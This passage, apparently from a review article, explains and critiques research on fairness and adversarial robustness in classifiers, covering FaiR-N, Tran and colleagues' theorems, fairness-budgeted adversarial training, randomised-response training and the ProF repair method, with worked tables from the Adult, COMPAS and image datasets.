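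Sharma and colleagues also measured distances in the features themselves. For each person, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate inputs, to find a nearby input that received a different decision. In these separate runs on Adult, the gap in burden, their measure of average recourse cost, was 0.68 with ordinary training and 0.06 with FaiR-N. Four methods designed for other kinds of group fairness left gaps of 0.16 to 0.23. Training with the first-order formula reduced the gap to 0.03 but took 472 seconds, compared with 324 for FaiR-N and 318 for ordinary training.

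This is good evidence that equalising logit gaps also narrowed the recourse gap between men and women in Adult. But the genetic search gives only upper bounds, so part of the change could come from differences in how well the search worked for each group. Sharma and colleagues didn't report the same check for the other datasets. They also didn't attack the networks, so the robustness index is their only evidence that the networks became more robust.

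### Why equal error rates can bring the boundary closer

In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue that fairness and robustness conflict. They define fairness as equal error rates across groups and attribute the conflict to the average distance from the boundary.

Their theorems concern a classifier with one feature and two equally common classes. The feature follows a normal distribution in each class, with standard deviation 1 in the class with the lower mean and K > 1 in the other. The classifier puts its threshold somewhere between the means, μ₋ and μ₊. The protected groups are the classes themselves, so fairness requires the same error rate in both classes. The threshold that achieves this is

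μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋)/(K + 1)

Under limits on K and on the size of an attack, Tran and colleagues proved that this threshold lies at or below the most accurate one, and that the most robust threshold lies at or above it. Suppose the means are 0 and 3, K is 2, and an attacker can change the feature by 0.5. The formulas then give these results:

| Threshold | Error rate, narrow class | Error rate, wide class | Overall error under attack | Average distance |
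|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates, 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 26.8% | 1.75 |
| Most accurate, 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 23.7% | 1.78 |
| Most robust, 1.74 | 4.1% | 26.4% | 23.0% | 1.84 |

They also proved that the fair threshold has the smallest average distance to people of any threshold between the means. If two classes of equal size have equal error rates, half of all people lie on each side of the threshold. The threshold is therefore the median, which is the point with the smallest average distance to everyone.

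In the example, fairness lowers the average distance by less than 2% but raises the error under attack by about three percentage points. An attack of 0.5 can change the decision only for people within 0.5 of the threshold, and the average distance is a poor guide to how many such people there are.

The result also depends on treating the classes as the groups. If men and women had identical distributions of features and outcomes, every threshold would give them equal error rates, and a fairness constraint would not move the boundary. The theorems therefore show only that fairness can reduce robustness.

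Tran and colleagues then trained deep networks on photographs of faces, clothing and the objects in CIFAR-10. They added a penalty for differences between each group's average loss and the overall loss. In CIFAR-10 and the clothing data, the groups were again the classes, such as ships or shirts. As the penalty increased, differences in accuracy between groups shrank, overall errors rose, and the measured average distance fell sharply.

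They measured distance by the difference between the two highest softmax probabilities, which can fall when a network becomes less confident, even if its boundary doesn't move. Their attacks give more direct evidence. In classifying faces by ethnicity, networks with the fairness penalty had their correct decisions changed by attacks at a rate up to 9% higher than networks without it. Adversarial training increased the measured distances, but a stronger fairness penalty reduced them again.

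To reduce the conflict, they replaced the usual loss with a ramp loss, which never exceeds 1 however badly the classifier misclassifies a case. Under an unbounded loss, a few badly misclassified people can dominate their group's average, so the fairness penalty moves the boundary a long way towards them. The ramp loss limits this movement, and it made the fair networks less vulnerable to attack.

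FaiR-N's higher robustness index does not contradict these findings, because the method's objective equalises recourse rather than error rates and separately rewards larger distances.

### Adversarial training within a fairness budget

Rivas and Frank combined adversarial training on the Adult data with a limit on the squared difference between the average probabilities of high income that the model predicts for men and women. A limit of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. The algorithm increases the penalty on this difference whenever the model exceeds the limit, so the designer chooses an acceptable difference instead of a penalty weight.

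The table gives averages over three runs for logistic regression and a network with 64 hidden neurons. The attack is the one from the previous section, with changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attack | Gap in positive predictions, attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.3% |
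| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 2.4% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.2 points | 1.9% |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 18.6% |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 3.3% |
| Network, adversarial with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 points | 3.0% |

Attack success is the share of correct decisions that the attack changed to wrong ones. It is a lower bound on the share of correctly classified people within 0.3 of the boundary, because the attack can fail on some of them. The budget roughly halved the gap between men and women without raising attack success, but it reduced accuracy.

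This is encouraging for anyone who wants both fairness and robustness, but it does not refute Tran and colleagues. Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the budget but without adversarial training, so they could not isolate the effect of fairness on robustness. A low attack success rate can also come from predicting the same outcome for more people. For example, no attack could change the prediction of a classifier that predicted low income for everyone.

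Most of the improvement in parity came from predicting high income for fewer men. Without an attack, the budget lowered the logistic regression's rate of high-income predictions by 8.4 points for men and raised it by only about 1 point for women. Among actual high earners, the share the model correctly identified fell by about 16 points for men and rose by about 5 for women, which turned a 17-point gap in men's favour into a 3-point gap in women's favour.

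With the tightest budget, 0.005, logistic regression's rates of positive predictions under attack differed by only 0.25 percentage points between men and women. But its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, was 20 points higher for women, and its balanced accuracy was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rivas and Frank proved that true positive rates can differ by any amount even when rates of positive predictions are equal.

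### Training that starts from a fair network

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for individual fairness at a similarity radius of zero, so that changing only a sensitive attribute never changes the decision. They want this to hold for every possible person, including those outside the training data.

The method starts with a network whose weights are all close to zero. Such a network is inaccurate but easy to verify. The verifier Fairify took between 2 and 38 minutes each to prove that the starting networks for six datasets were fair. In earlier work, Fairify had not proved any of 25 trained networks fair.

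Training then uses randomised response, a technique from survey research that protects respondents by sometimes replacing their true answer with a random one. Each time the algorithm reads a person's sensitive attribute, it keeps the true value with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + m − 1)

where m is the number of possible values, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the attribute's effects on the weights cancel out on average. For an attribute coded as −1 or +1, the condition on a weight attached directly to it requires both values to be equally likely. The training data then contain a coin flip in place of the attribute.

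The researchers tested the finished networks by changing the sensitive attribute of each person in the test data. No decisions changed on any dataset. With ordinary training, between 3% and 36% of decisions changed on five of the datasets, and 74% changed when the researchers altered gender in data about law students. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on COMPAS, from 72.5% to 67.8%. On the census data, training took only 2% longer than usual.

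Zhang and Sun's theorem covers only the expected result of an update, although they describe the finished networks as provably fair. In an actual run, a finite number of random draws can leave the weights slightly affected by the attribute. They bound the probability of large deviations, which is weaker than a proof about the finished network. They used the verifier only on the starting networks.

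A lender could get the same guarantee with certainty by leaving the sensitive attribute out of the network's inputs. Zhang and Sun did not include this simple alternative in their comparison. Neither approach prevents other features from revealing the attribute or ensures that people with slightly different incomes receive the same decision.

### Repairing a network after training

In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) change an existing network so that it treats everyone within each chosen neighbourhood alike. A neighbourhood contains a person from the data and everyone who differs from that person only in sensitive attributes. In some experiments, one other feature could also differ slightly, such as weekly working hours by one hour.

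Their program, ProF, takes 100 people from the training data and repairs the network in two stages:

1. It uses bound propagation to calculate how much the outputs of the last hidden layer can vary within each neighbourhood. It then adjusts the earlier layers to shrink these ranges, using a small set of training data to preserve accuracy.
2. It looks for the smallest change to the final layer's weights that provably gives everyone in each neighbourhood the same decision. This is a mixed-integer program, with a 0-1 variable for each of the 100 people that determines whether the network accepts or rejects their neighbourhood.

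Tighter bounds allow smaller repairs. In an example from the paper, the final score is 1 − 0.1a − 0.1b, and the hidden outputs a and b can each be as high as 14. If both could be 14 at once, the score could fall to −1.8, and keeping it from going below zero would require shrinking both weights from 0.1 to about 0.036. But a and b depend on the same inputs, and bounds that account for this limit their sum to at most 19.6, so shrinking the weights to about 0.051 is enough.

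Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks for the Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing data, with nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. On average, 9.2% of the 100 chosen people received unfair decisions before the repair, and none did afterwards. The share in the full datasets fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. Among 100,000 randomly generated inputs, it fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. The best competing method left 3.0% of the people in the full datasets with unfair decisions.

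Repairs took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. For age in the COMPAS data, the unfair share fell from 45% to 0.5%, and accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.3%. When similar people could also differ slightly in another feature, the average unfair share in the full datasets fell from 6.7% to 0.5%.

Only the result for the 100 neighbourhoods is proved. For race in the Adult data, 1.5% of people, or about 720 of 48,842, still received unfair decisions after the repair. The final stage chooses whichever common decision requires the smallest change in weights, so if a network accepts a man and rejects an otherwise identical woman, the repair can result in both being rejected.
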